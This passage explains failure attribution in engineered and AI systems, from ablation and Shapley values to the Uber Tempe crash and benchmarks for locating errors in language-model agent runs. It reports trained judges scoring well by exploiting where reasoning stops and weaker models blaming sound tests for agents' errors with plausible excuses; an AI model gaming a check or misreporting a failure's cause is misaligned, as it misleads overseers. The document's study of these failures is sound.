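Ng illustrates this with an invented face-recognition system. It removes the background from a photo, finds the face, locates the eyes, nose and mouth, and passes them to a classifier that identifies the person. Ng makes the parts perfect one at a time, keeping each correction when adding the next.

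| Part made perfect | Accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | |
| Background removal | 85.1% | 0.1 |
| Face detection | 91% | 5.9 |
| Locating the eyes | 95% | 4 |
| Locating the nose | 96% | 1 |
| Locating the mouth | 97% | 1 |
| Classifier | 100% | 3 |

Ng concludes that face detection and locating the eyes have the most room for improvement. Background removal comes first in the table, so improving it alone could add at most 0.1 points.

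The other gains are harder to interpret because each was measured with all the earlier parts already perfect. A perfect classifier would always identify the right person, so correcting it first would have raised accuracy from 85 to 100 percent and left no gain from correcting the other parts. Correcting it added only 3 points because the earlier parts had already been corrected.

Ng also describes the reverse procedure, *ablative analysis*, which removes parts from a good system one at a time. In the example, a spam filter's accuracy falls from 99.9 to 94 percent as engineers remove six groups of features. Removing the features that analyse the email's text accounts for 3.9 points of the loss. The procedure shows how much each existing part contributes, but the results again depend on the order in which engineers change the parts.

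### Averaging over the orders

Suppose a system succeeds 60 percent of the time. Correcting its observations raises this to 62 percent, correcting its predictive model raises it to 63 percent, and correcting both raises it to 90 percent.

| Order | Gain from correcting observations | Gain from correcting the predictive model |
|---|---|---|
| Observations first | 2 | 28 |
| Predictive model first | 27 | 3 |
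| Average | 14.5 | 15.5 |

Suppose the tank's sensor reads 10 cm too low and the model predicts a rise of 5 cm instead of 15. When the true level is 80 cm, the controller forecasts 70 + 5 = 75 cm and leaves the pump off. Correcting either fault alone raises the forecast to 85 cm, below the limit of 90, so the pump stays off. Correcting both raises it to 95 cm and turns the pump on.

The averages in the last row are *Shapley values*, which come from a game theory method for dividing a joint gain among the contributors. With more than two parts, the calculation averages each part's gain over every possible order of correction. The values always add up to the total gain, here 30 points, and don't depend on which part someone corrected first. This makes them useful for summarising how much of the shortfall involves each part, or for sharing credit between two teams that have both finished their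 repairs.

Shapley values alone can't determine which repairs to make. The predictive model's Shapley value is 15.5 points, but repairing only that model gains just 3. Two systems can even have the same Shapley values and need opposite repair plans.

| | No correction | Observations corrected | Predictive model corrected | Both corrected | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60% | 62% | 63% | 90% | 14.5 and 15.5 |
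| System B | 60% | 87% | 88% | 90% | 14.5 and 15.5 |

Suppose each repair costs the equivalent of 10 points of success. In system A, making either repair alone produces a net loss of 7 or 8 points, but making both produces a net gain of 10. In system B, making either repair alone produces a net gain of 17 or 18 points, and adding the other would reduce that gain by 7 or 8.

The engineer therefore needs the results for each combination of corrections, and the number of combinations doubles with each added part. Ng's six-part system has 64 combinations, and the table above covers seven of them. Testing each part alone, each pair and all the parts together is a reasonable compromise, since it would reveal both of the patterns above.

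### Human corrections in an image-captioning system

Oracle substitution requires knowing what each part should have produced, and engineers often have no record of this. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) paid online workers to supply the correct outputs for a system that captions photos. The system's visual detector lists words for what is in the photo. A simple statistical language model, which never receives the photo, turns these words into 500 possible captions. A reranker picks the caption that best fits the photo.

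Workers corrected the detector's words, removed captions that were badly written or made no sense, and chose the best of the reranker's top ten. The researchers fed these corrections back into the system and had workers rate the new captions for 1,000 photos.

| Part corrected | Satisfactory captions | Gain in points | Cost of the corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 | $450 |
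| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 | $900 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 | $250 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 | $1,600 |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter most, but correcting the reranker helped more, perhaps partly because the reranker comes last in the pipeline. A person choosing among ten captions can avoid one that mentions an object the detector wrongly listed, so some of the reranker's gain comes from repairing earlier mistakes, as with Ng's classifier. Correcting the reranker can't help when none of the ten captions is suitable, which was the judgment of most workers for 19.2 percent of the photos.

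Correcting one part could also make the whole system worse. When workers corrected only the activities in the detector's list, the share of satisfactory captions fell from 57.8 to 57.1 percent. A drop this small could be due to chance, but an automatic score that compares captions with human-written ones also fell, from 0.974 to 0.948.

Fixing one part can make the system's output worse. For a photo of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After workers removed it from the list, the language model wrote a worse caption, about a person, because a teddy bear wearing glasses was unlikely according to its statistics. Nushi and colleagues note that fixing an earlier part can also make the output worse when engineers have tuned a later part to compensate for the earlier part's mistakes. This happened with the tank's retrained predictive model after a technician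 replaced the faulty sensor.

The separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 from correcting everything, so the parts interacted much less on average than in system A. But an average can hide photos where a correction helped only in combination with another, or did harm. *Towards Accountable AI* (Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz, 2018) makes the general point that single-score measures hide important shortcomings.

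The experiment covers only one captioning system, so its ranking of the parts may not apply to other systems. It also simulates perfect parts, which engineers can rarely build. Nushi and colleagues suggest also testing partial corrections, which would give a more realistic estimate of what a repair could achieve.

A part's apparent importance also depends on how often it and the other parts fail. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) simulated a self-driving car whose perception and driving policy could both fail, and found that policy failures dominated the accident risk. But in the simulations that combined both kinds of failure, they set the chance of overlooking a hazard at 1 in 10,000 or less, and they describe even 1 in 1,000 as probably very optimistic. Perception could matter much more in a car that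 overlooks hazards more often.

### Finding every set of faults that fits the evidence

When engineers can't substitute correct results, they can still work out which combinations of faults would explain what they observed. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, sets out a formal method. It starts with a description of how each part behaves when it is working and a record of what happened. A *diagnosis* is then a set of parts that meets two conditions:

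1. The record is consistent with these parts being faulty and all the others working.
2. No smaller set within it meets the first condition.

To find the diagnoses, the investigator first looks for *conflict sets*, which are groups of parts that can't all be working. Every diagnosis must include at least one part from each conflict set. Removing any part from a diagnosis must leave at least one conflict set unrepresented.

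Cases a and d of the tank have the same log, in which the sensor read 70, the model predicted a rise of 15, the pump stayed off and the gauge read 95. If the sensor, predictive model and gauge had all been right, the gauge would have read 85. These three parts therefore form a conflict set, and each is a diagnosis by itself. The policy is not in the set because it was right to leave the pump off at a forecast of 85. The engineer then measures the final level with a rod. For simplicity, we assume in the table that the rod is reliable and all readings are exact.

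| Rod reading | Conflict sets | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Not taken | Sensor, model and gauge | Sensor; model; gauge |
| 95 | Sensor and model | Sensor; model |
| 85 | Gauge | Gauge |
| 90 | Sensor and model; gauge | Sensor with gauge; model with gauge |

A reading of 90 rules out all three of the original diagnoses. If only the sensor or only the model were faulty, the level would be 95, and if only the gauge were faulty, it would be 85. So at least two parts must be faulty, including the gauge. Reiter proves that new measurements can replace old diagnoses in this way with ones that include more faulty parts. Eliminating parts until one remains is therefore safe only if there is a single fault.

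Diagnoses that meet the second condition can contain different numbers of parts. In Reiter's example of a five-gate circuit that adds binary digits, one diagnosis is a single faulty gate and the other two are pairs of gates. If each gate has a 1 percent chance of being faulty, independently of the others, a particular single fault is about 100 times as likely as a particular pair. Faults are less likely to be independent in an AI system whose parts learned from the same bad data.

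The method also needs a description of correct behaviour for every part. That is easy to write for a gauge or a logic gate, but much harder for a neural network that turns images into actions.

### Choosing the next measurement

If several diagnoses remain, the engineer should take the measurement expected to leave the least uncertainty. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) presents a method for choosing this measurement, which uses *entropy* to measure uncertainty. To calculate entropy, we multiply each diagnosis's probability p by log₂(1/p) and add up the results. Entropy is 0 bits when one diagnosis is certain and 1 bit when only two are possible and they are equally likely.

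Suppose the tank's fault recurs every hour and only one part is faulty. Based on past experience, we assume a 50 percent chance that it is the sensor, 25 percent that it is the model, and 25 percent that it is the gauge. The entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. The table shows the result each measurement would give if each part were at fault, and the average entropy that would remain after the measurement.

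| Measurement | If the sensor is faulty | If the model is faulty | If the gauge is faulty | Expected entropy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rod at the start of the hour | 80 | 70 | 70 | 0.50 bits |
| Rod at the end of the hour | 95 | 95 | 85 | 0.69 bits |
| Flow meter, showing the rise | 15 | 25 | 15 | 0.69 bits |

Measuring at the start is best because it splits the probability in half. A reading of 80 means the sensor is at fault, and a reading of 70 leaves two equally likely faults, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 bits. Measuring at the end would identify the gauge as the faulty part a quarter of the time. In the other cases, the sensor would be twice as likely as the model to be at fault, leaving 0.92 bits of uncertainty.

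The method looks only one measurement ahead, because comparing whole sequences takes too much computing. It also assumes that all measurements are equally easy to make, but if the tank already has a flow meter, for example, it makes sense to read that first. Finally, it assumes that faults are steady, so an investigator would have to repeat each measurement for an AI agent that behaves differently on each run.

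An example from de Kleer and Williams shows how stopping a diagnosis too soon can put the blame on a working part. Their circuit has three multipliers and two adders, each with a 1 percent chance of being faulty. One multiplier and one adder are faulty, and their errors cancel at one of the circuit's two outputs. After an engineer measures both outputs, the most likely explanations are a fault in another multiplier or a fault in the other adder, each with a probability of 0.478. The next measurement raises the probability for that adder to 0.942, although it works correctly. The faulty pair becomes the most likely explanation only after two more measurements, with a probability of 0.970.

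De Kleer and Williams suggest stopping when the probability of one diagnosis approaches a threshold such as 0.9, or higher if a mistake would be serious. In their example, a threshold of 0.9 would have led the engineer to replace a working part. They describe this combination of faults as unusual, but engineers often create something like it when they add a workaround that offsets a fault they haven't found.

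### Distinguishing misperception from slips

An investigator who has no access to a system's internal values, or who is studying a person, has to infer the source of errors from actions. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* does this by comparing how well different combinations of blind spots and random slips explain the actions.

Suppose a robot should collect green objects and avoid red ones. It handles 8 of 10 green objects correctly but only 2 of 10 red ones. A robot that can't see colour, treats everything as green and slips 20 percent of the time would be about 47 times as likely to produce this record as one that sees colour and slips half the time. Most of the errors are on red objects, which suggests that the robot can't see colour.

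If the investigator had seen only the red objects, the record would be ambiguous. A robot that can't see colour and slips 20 percent of the time is exactly as likely to mishandle 8 of 10 red objects as one that sees colour and slips 80 percent of the time. To tell the two robots apart, the investigator needs examples where the suspected blind spot makes no difference.

To make this inference, the observer has to know more than the actions: the true situation at each step, the best action in that situation, and which actions were errors. An observer may know all three in a simulator, but the observer of a new AI system often lacks at least one.

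The researchers tested the method on a simulated agent that could not distinguish red from green and chose 10 percent of its actions at random. After 100 observations, the method gave a 70 percent probability to the correct blind spot. It was much worse at estimating how often the agent slipped, and its most likely value was 40 percent, the highest it could choose. Including slips was still worthwhile, because a version that assumed almost no slips wrongly attributed many of them to extra blind spots when the agent acted at random 30 percent of the time.

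In a second test, people prepared dishes from memory in a mock kitchen where they couldn't tell the salt from the sugar. About 24 percent of their actions were errors. Confusing salt and sugar accounted for 7 percentage points, and memory lapses and other mistakes for the other 17. The method identified the exact set of blind spots about 30 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent for random guessing. That is too unreliable to justify an expensive repair without further checks.

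The researchers acknowledge that some data have several equally good explanations. Their category for slips also includes carelessness, lack of training and wrong beliefs about how the world works, so the method can't separate a model error from a policy error or a fault in execution.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found faults in several parts of the driving system and in the safety arrangements around it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* describes a dry road with street lighting, so poor conditions were not an obvious explanation.

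The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to a finding quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. *Blind Spot*, a summary of the case, describes what happened next.

| Time before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| From 5.6 seconds | Detected Herzberg, but kept changing its classification and restarted its tracking each time |
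| 1.5 seconds | Planned to swerve around her as if she were a stationary object |
| 1.2 seconds | Identified a moving bicycle on a collision course, abandoned the swerve and began to slow gradually |
| 0.2 seconds | Alerted the human operator, who took the wheel |

The changing classifications were observation errors, because the sensors had detected Herzberg but the system misread the data. Restarting the tracking was a separate design fault, because it discarded her past movement, which was still useful after her label changed. As a result, the system did not detect that she was moving into the car's path. The planned swerve was not necessarily a policy error, since steering around a stationary object can be reasonable.

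A correct label might not have been enough for the system to predict Herzberg's path. According to Smart Cities Dive, because she was outside a crosswalk, the system did not predict that she would cross. Engineers could test this with oracle substitution, replaying the saved sensor data with only the correct label, with only the tracking history preserved, and with both, to see when the system first predicts her path in each case.

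The system's response was also limited once it recognised the danger. Uber's developers had disabled its emergency steering and braking because these were known to behave erratically. Streetsblog USA reports that Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in automatic braking, which was incompatible with Uber's own system.

Emergency braking would probably have made the crash less severe, but it might not have prevented it. The car was travelling at 40 miles per hour 1.2 seconds before impact, so it was about 21 metres from Herzberg. If it had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, a firm stop on a dry road, it would have hit her at about 10 miles per hour. Any delay in the brakes would have made the impact faster.

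Because emergency braking was off, Uber depended on the operator to pay attention. Fortune (2019) reports that the operator was watching a video on a mobile device, and that Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one less than five months earlier. The unit running the tests also had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. Each finding supports a different repair, and no single repair would have fixed every fault.

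| Finding | Repair it supports | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| The system misclassified Herzberg and lost track of her movement | Improve classification, keep the tracking history, and predict crossings outside crosswalks | No hard braking if the system recognised some other danger late |
| Emergency braking was off | Make it reliable, then turn it on | Late recognition |
| The only operator was not watching the road | Monitor operators, or restore the second one | Software faults that a person has to catch in time |
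| Uber had no formal safety plan | Write one, and review any decision to remove a safeguard | The existing faults, until a review finds them |

The NTSB also recommended changes outside Uber. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, to set requirements for companies testing such systems (NHTSA, 2020).

Uber made extensive changes to its software and told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. At 40 miles per hour, the car would have been more than 70 metres away, about three times the distance it needed to stop. The claim is plausible, but it comes from the company and concerns a crash its engineers had already studied. It does not show how the new software would handle a different hazard, or whether the car would be safe if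 the software failed again.

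## How well automated methods locate errors in language-model agents

A language-model agent can take dozens of steps on one task, and some systems divide the work among several agents. Reading the record of a failed run by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defined the problem in the form most later work uses. Given the record of a failed run, a method has to identify the step whose error decided the failure and the agent that took it.

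### The decisive error

A step contains a *decisive error* if correcting that step and continuing the run from there would turn the failure into a success. If a run contains several such steps, a method for locating errors should identify the earliest. The definition assumes that the run was correctly judged a failure, so the evaluator needs checking first.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which agents had to count the films that two rankings have in common. The correct count was six.

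| Step | What happened | Would correcting it save the run? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | One agent retrieved a table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it | There was nothing to correct |
| 16 | Another agent compared the rankings but counted *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten instead of *Demon Slayer* | Yes |
| 19 | The system gave the answer as five | Yes |

The decisive error is at step 16. Correcting step 19 would also have produced the right answer, but correcting the last step would save almost any run, so the decisive error is defined as the earliest one whose correction would do so. The step must also be wrong. Step 12 was sound, so it doesn't qualify, even though adding a note there to look carefully at tenth place might also have saved the run.

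Zhang and colleagues published Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs from 127 systems, with the decisive step in each run labeled by people. The records average 9 steps for systems assembled by an algorithm and 29 for systems designed by people.

The best method in the original study identified the right agent in 53.5 percent of runs. A different method was best at identifying the right step, at 14.2 percent, which is close to guessing. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) later picked steps at random from the same benchmark and were right 16.4 percent of the time on the short records and 5.8 percent on the long ones.

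### Asking a language model to judge the record

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of using a language model as the judge. An *all-at-once* judge reads the entire record and picks a step. A *step-by-step* judge reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it labels decisive. A *binary search* judge predicts which half of the record contains the error and repeats this on that half, so a record of 29 steps takes about five predictions.

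The all-at-once judge was best at identifying the responsible agent, and the step-by-step judge was best at identifying the step. A likely reason is that having every step helps the all-at-once judge identify the agent but gives it many steps to choose from, while the step-by-step judge stops early and so has no evidence of what a mistake led to.

Judges also tend to pick a step that comes after the actual error. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call the cause *downstream contamination*. In one Who&When record, a wrong click at step 12 took the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agent's later failed attempts to recover look worse than the click.

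The SOAP method scores each step by how much it looks like an error, then adds a share of the scores of later steps that depend on it. Suppose a click scores 5 and a failed retry that depends on it scores 6. With a share of one half, the click's total is 5 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. The retry has no steps after it, so its total stays at 6.

### Tracing dependencies between steps

DeFA, the method of Deng and colleagues, has a language model reconstruct how information moved through the run before it assigns any blame:

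1. It links each step to the later steps that used it. Some links follow from the format of the record, such as a tool request and its result. Others depend on content, such as a calculation that uses a retrieved value.
2. It examines every step for a possible departure from what the task required.
3. It traces each suspect back to its sources and forward to its effects, noting whether later steps repeated, amplified or corrected the mistake.
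4. It asks of each plausible cause whether a correct alternative was available at that point and whether taking it would have saved the run.

For the film count, this gives the chain 12 → 16 → 19. Comparing the table at step 12 with how step 16 used it shows that the information was correct until step 16 introduced the error.

DeFA splits long records into segments. The language model reads one segment in full alongside summaries of the others, so it can miss details that the summaries omit. The last question in the list is only a thought experiment, because DeFA doesn't rerun anything.

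### Replaying the run with one step corrected

Rerunning the system from a corrected step tests the definition directly. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried this on TraceElephant, its benchmark of 220 failed runs that come with the software needed to repeat them. An agent read the full record of a run, proposed candidate steps, and reran the system from those steps to check them.

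Replay raised step accuracy from 30.3 to 33.3 percent, a gain of about seven runs out of 220. Agent accuracy barely changed, rising from 65.9 to 66.7 percent.

The gain may be small because replay can only test the candidate steps it is given and single reruns are weak evidence. Suppose a run succeeds 80 percent of the time after the right correction and 30 percent of the time with no correction. A single success then favours the proposed step by less than 3 to 1, so investigators need several reruns both with and without the correction. Replay also can't show that a step is the *earliest* decisive error unless someone has tested the plausible steps before it.

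### Training on internal signals

A language model internally represents each piece of text it reads as a long list of numbers, called a *hidden state*. ReCast, the method of Jin and colleagues, locates errors using these numbers instead of the model's written answer. It passes the record through an open-weight language model and averages the hidden states for each step. It keeps the layers that best separate decisive steps from others in labelled examples, and adds a measure of how far each step departs from the average step in successful runs. A small network trained on labelled failures then scores every step, and ReCast selects the step with the highest score.

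*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence for its conclusion that a language model's hidden states contain more information about a failure than its written answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of small language models. With Qwen 7B, the classifier found the labelled step in 47.6 percent of short Who&When records, compared with 14.3 percent for the best prompt. But the classifier had been trained on labelled examples and the prompted model had not, so part of the difference may arise because the classifier learned which steps annotators tend to choose.

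### The best results of 2026

The table shows how often each method named the exact step on Who&When. The combined figures weight short and long records by their numbers.

| Method | Language model | Records tested | Short records | Long records | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeFA (Deng and colleagues) | GLM-5.2 | 184 | Not reported | Not reported | 52.7% |
| Direct prompting (Zheng and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Terra | About 91 | 52.4% | 35.7% | 47.3% |
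| Direct prompting (Zheng and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.8 | About 91 | 46.0% | 39.3% | 44.0% |
| SOAP (Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-9B | About 92 | 47.6% | 34.5% | 43.5% |
| ReCast (Jin and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-27B | 182 | 45.4% | 33.3% | 41.6% |

All of these results are far above the original 14.2 percent, but they can't be reliably ranked against each other because the studies used different language models and different parts of the benchmark, and some of the groups are tiny. Opus 4.8's 39.3 percent on long records is 11 out of 28, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 24 to 58 percent.

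Comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons across studies. Deng and colleagues ran eight methods with each of three language models, and DeFA beat the next best by 7.6 to 9.8 points. Nobody has run DeFA and direct prompting with GPT-5.6 on the same records, so it isn't clear how much DeFA improves on direct prompting with the strongest models.

The advantage also depends on whether the exact step is needed. With the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeFA named the exact step in 48.9 percent of runs and an all-at-once judge in 14.7 percent. When Deng and colleagues accepted any answer within three steps of the label, the all-at-once judge scored 72.8 percent and DeFA 69.0 percent. An engineer who will read the surrounding steps anyway may need only the all-at-once judge, which uses a single prompt.

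Some of the remaining errors occur because the records contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21 percent of the Who&When runs, a developer could not reliably find the cause from the outputs alone. TraceElephant keeps the inputs. When the researchers hid them and the description of the system, step accuracy fell from 30 to 17 percent and agent accuracy fell from 66 to 54 percent. Saving the inputs made far more difference than replay.

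TraceElephant also tests how well methods transfer. After training on other data, ReCast found the labelled step in 35.7 percent of runs from one of TraceElephant's systems and 27.0 percent from another. SOAP scored 35.7 and 23.2 percent on the same two systems without being given the correct answers to the tasks. Having those answers helps only a little: in the study by Chen and colleagues, the best method without replay scored 30.3 percent with the correct answer and 26.1 percent without it.

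Methods score much higher when researchers plant the errors. In Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, an added instruction makes an agent go wrong at a chosen step, so the error's location is known without an annotator. DeFA found the step in 76 to 80 percent of 300 such runs. ReCast found it in 91.4 percent after training on other runs from the same benchmark.

### High scores without comparing steps

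Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested whether such scores prove that a method has traced the error. A step is usually wrong only in light of another step. For example, if an agent says it has a book ready to put away, a judge has to look back to see that it never found the book. Xu and Gao built simple predictors that could not look back, and on each of three benchmarks at least one of them matched or beat the language model GPT-4.1.

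In two Who&When Pro systems whose records include the agent's reasoning, a classifier found nearly all the planted errors using only the frequencies of words in one step at a time. It found the error in all 311 runs of a text-game agent called ALFAgent, compared with 58.8 percent for GPT-4.1, and in 95.2 percent of 3,276 runs of the other system. The planted errors evidently had recognisable wording, although deleting the most obvious repeated phrases hardly affected the classifier's accuracy.

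ALFAgent's records had an even simpler flaw, because the agent's reasoning stopped after the planted error in 310 of the 311 runs. A rule that picked the last step with any reasoning, regardless of what the reasoning said, was therefore right 99.7 percent of the time.

To see whether judges used this flaw, Xu and Gao filled in the missing reasoning after the error with plausible text.

| Judge | Accuracy on the original runs | Points lost after the change |
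|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, without special training | 58.8% | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, without special training | 57.2% | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the benchmark's labels | 99.7–100% | 31–36 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on the benchmark's labels | 99.7–100% | 98–99 |

The trained judges had learned where the reasoning stops. Their scores were near-perfect before the change, but after it the larger model was wrong on about a third of the runs and the smaller one on almost all of them. An engineer could not have predicted these failures from the original scores. The untrained judges had lower scores before the change but mostly kept them afterward, which suggests that they were reading the content.

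AFTraj, another benchmark, mixes 108 planted errors with 55 natural ones, which agents made on their own. A classifier that saw one turn at a time and GPT-4.1 were each right on 82 of the 163 runs, but on largely different ones. The classifier found 65.7 percent of the planted errors and 20.0 percent of the natural ones, compared with 48.1 and 54.5 percent for GPT-4.1. If half of the errors had been natural, GPT-4.1 would have been right on 51 percent of the runs and the classifier on 43 percent. The natural errors also came mostly from different kinds of task than the planted ones, which may explain some of the difference.

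Aegis, where the answer is the set of faulty agents, had a weakness in its scoring. The *F1 score* combines the share of accusations that are correct with the share of faulty agents found. If a third of the agents are faulty, accusing everyone finds them all and is correct a third of the time, for an F1 score of 2 × (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.50, or 50 percent. On Aegis, accusing everyone scored 49.2 percent and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0 percent. When Xu and Gao required exactly the right set, accusing everyone scored 1.5 percent and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7 percent.

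The audit didn't cover the original Who&When, DeFA or ReCast. But ReCast scored 91.4 percent after training on Who&When Pro, and about half of that dataset's text records come from the system where the one-step classifier scored 95.2 percent. The 91.4 percent is a poor guide to ReCast's accuracy on natural failures, where its scores range from 27 to 45 percent.

### Several defensible answers

Natural failures contain no planted cues, but someone has to decide which step was decisive, and experts often disagree. In TraceElephant, the annotators' first independent labels agreed at 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion, which didn't show that the rejected answers were wrong.

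Zhang and colleagues define the decisive error as the earliest one, but they told their annotators to choose the most serious mistake. The two rules can give different labels when a run has a small early mistake and a more serious later one.

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that we often shouldn't expect a single correct answer about where a run went wrong. They had three experts independently mark every faulty step in 289 failed runs, explain each choice and describe what the agent should have done. The experts disagreed in up to about 60 percent of cases. In one example, an analyst who expected the agents to start by searching the web marked a step as faulty, while another considered the same step sound because they thought it acceptable to start by writing code.

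MP-Bench, a benchmark by In and colleagues, keeps all the experts' answers and ranks the steps by how many experts chose them as the error. The researchers report that language models, when sampled several times, recover many of the experts' answers and give similar reasons. They conclude that the models' earlier poor scores came from the benchmarks rather than a lack of ability.

That conclusion is too strong. A method that may give several answers, on a test that accepts several, will match more often even when it guesses. Each planted error in Who&When Pro has one known location, and untrained judges still missed about 40 percent of those in ALFAgent. The disagreement does mean that some answers scored as wrong on Who&When are reasonable, and that 100 percent is not a realistic score to expect.

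### Who is to blame for a missed error

Two benchmarks can also label the same failure differently because they use different conventions. Chen and colleagues assign a failure to the point where it became inevitable. If a later agent is supposed to catch a mistake and misses it, they hold that agent responsible, because the run could still have been saved until then.

Suppose a researcher agent states a city's population as 2.1 million without looking it up, when the true figure is 1.2 million. A verifier agent, instructed to check every figure against a source, approves the figure, and a writer agent puts it in the final answer.

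| Convention | Agent held responsible | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest error whose correction would save the run (Who&When) | Researcher | Make the researcher look figures up |
| Point at which the failure became inevitable (TraceElephant) | Verifier | Make the verifier check properly |

If the system had no verifier, both conventions would attribute the failure to the researcher. Adding a verifier shifts the blame to it under the second convention. Suppose the researcher makes such a mistake in 100 of 1,000 runs and the verifier catches 80 of them. The first convention attributes the remaining 20 failures to the researcher, while the second attributes them to the verifier, even though the verifier prevented the other 80.

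Neither label shows which part to repair. Halving the researcher's mistakes from 100 to 50 would leave 10 failures, because the verifier misses 20 percent of mistakes. Halving the verifier's miss rate to 10 percent would also leave 10 failures, so the engineer should choose whichever repair is easier.

The conventions also affect the scores. A method that always names the researcher would be right on Who&When and wrong on TraceElephant. Jin and colleagues define the target as the earliest decisive error, so some of ReCast's misses on TraceElephant may result from differences in convention. A team that uses automated attribution should write down its own attribution rule and check that the method follows it.

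### A step is not an error family

A method can correctly identify the step where an agent went wrong without showing what kind of error the agent made there. Suppose an agent books a connecting flight that leaves 40 minutes after the first one lands, and the traveller misses it. The decisive step is the booking, but the error could have several causes.

| What happened at the booking step | Error family |
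|---|---|
| The agent had an out-of-date arrival time | Observation error |
| The agent had the right times but expected the transfer to take 20 minutes when it takes 60 | Model error |
| The agent expected the transfer to take 60 minutes and booked the flight anyway | Policy error |

Each type of error calls for a different repair, and identifying the type requires the comparisons described in earlier sections. In the film count example, the record includes a correct table that the agent misread, so step 16 was an observation error. A record of the agent's outputs without the table could not establish that.

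Automated methods are much worse at classifying errors than at finding them. On Who&When Pro, Deng and colleagues also tested whether methods could identify the type of failure, such as a hallucination or a wrong tool setting. With GLM-5.2, DeFA identified the right step in 80.3 percent of runs but the right type in only 41.0 percent. These types don't correspond to the four error families, but there is no reason to expect the families to be easier to classify.

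A coarser distinction seems easier to make. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang built a system that decides whether a coding task failed because of the agent or because of a defect in the task, such as an unreliable test or a broken environment. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their best configuration, which could run code to investigate, scored 0.833 against human labels, compared with 0.929 between humans. Weaker language models too often attributed the agent's errors to the task and gave plausible explanations for doing so, so a team that relied on one of them would end up changing sound tests.

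### When to act without human review

The accuracy needed depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *a* be the chance that an automated attribution leads to the right repair, *R* the cost of having a person review it, and *H* the cost of a wrong repair, including the time until someone notices. If the reviewer is always right, reviewing costs *R* and acting at once costs (1 − *a*) × *H* on average. Acting at once is cheaper when

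*a* > 1 − *R*/*H*

| Cost of a wrong repair, compared with a review | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|
| Twice as much | 50% |
| 5 times | 80% |
| 10 times | 90% |
| 100 times | 99% |

An automated method can be less accurate and still be worth using without human review if the reviewer also makes mistakes. If a wrong repair costs 10 times as much as a review, the accuracy the method needs falls from 90 percent with a perfect reviewer to 80 percent with one who is right 90 percent of the time.

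At DeFA's 52.7 percent accuracy on Who&When, acting without review would be justified only if a wrong repair cost no more than about 2.1 times as much as a review. The actual limit is lower, because a repair can be wrong even when the method finds the right step. On present evidence, automated attribution to a step should not by itself trigger retraining, a change to a safeguard or anything else that is expensive or hard to undo. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) also lists finding root causes in long runs as an open problem.

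Automated diagnoses can still be useful when acting on them takes little effort and is easy to undo. Deng and colleagues gave DeFA's diagnoses to a program that writes reusable advice for an agent. The agent's accuracy on later test tasks was 6 to 15 points higher than when the program used its own analysis. The program combines lessons from many runs, which may dilute the effect of one wrong diagnosis.

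Attribution can also give a reviewer a shortlist of steps to check. On one of TraceElephant's systems, ReCast's five highest-scoring steps included the labelled one in 78.0 percent of runs, compared with 35.7 percent for its first choice alone. But five random picks would have included it about 60 percent of the time if these records had around eight candidate steps, as the one-in-eight accuracy of a single random pick suggests. Shortlists should save more work on long records, although the methods are least accurate on those.

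A team that wants to drop human review needs to measure the method's accuracy on its own system, using natural failures that people have labelled without seeing the automated answer. A high accuracy threshold requires a large sample. If the method is right on 96 of 100 failures, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 90 to 98 percent, which barely supports a requirement of 90 percent. The team should repeat the measurement whenever the agents change, because a method can depend on a peculiarity of the old system, as the trained judges depended on ALFAgent's missing reasoning.

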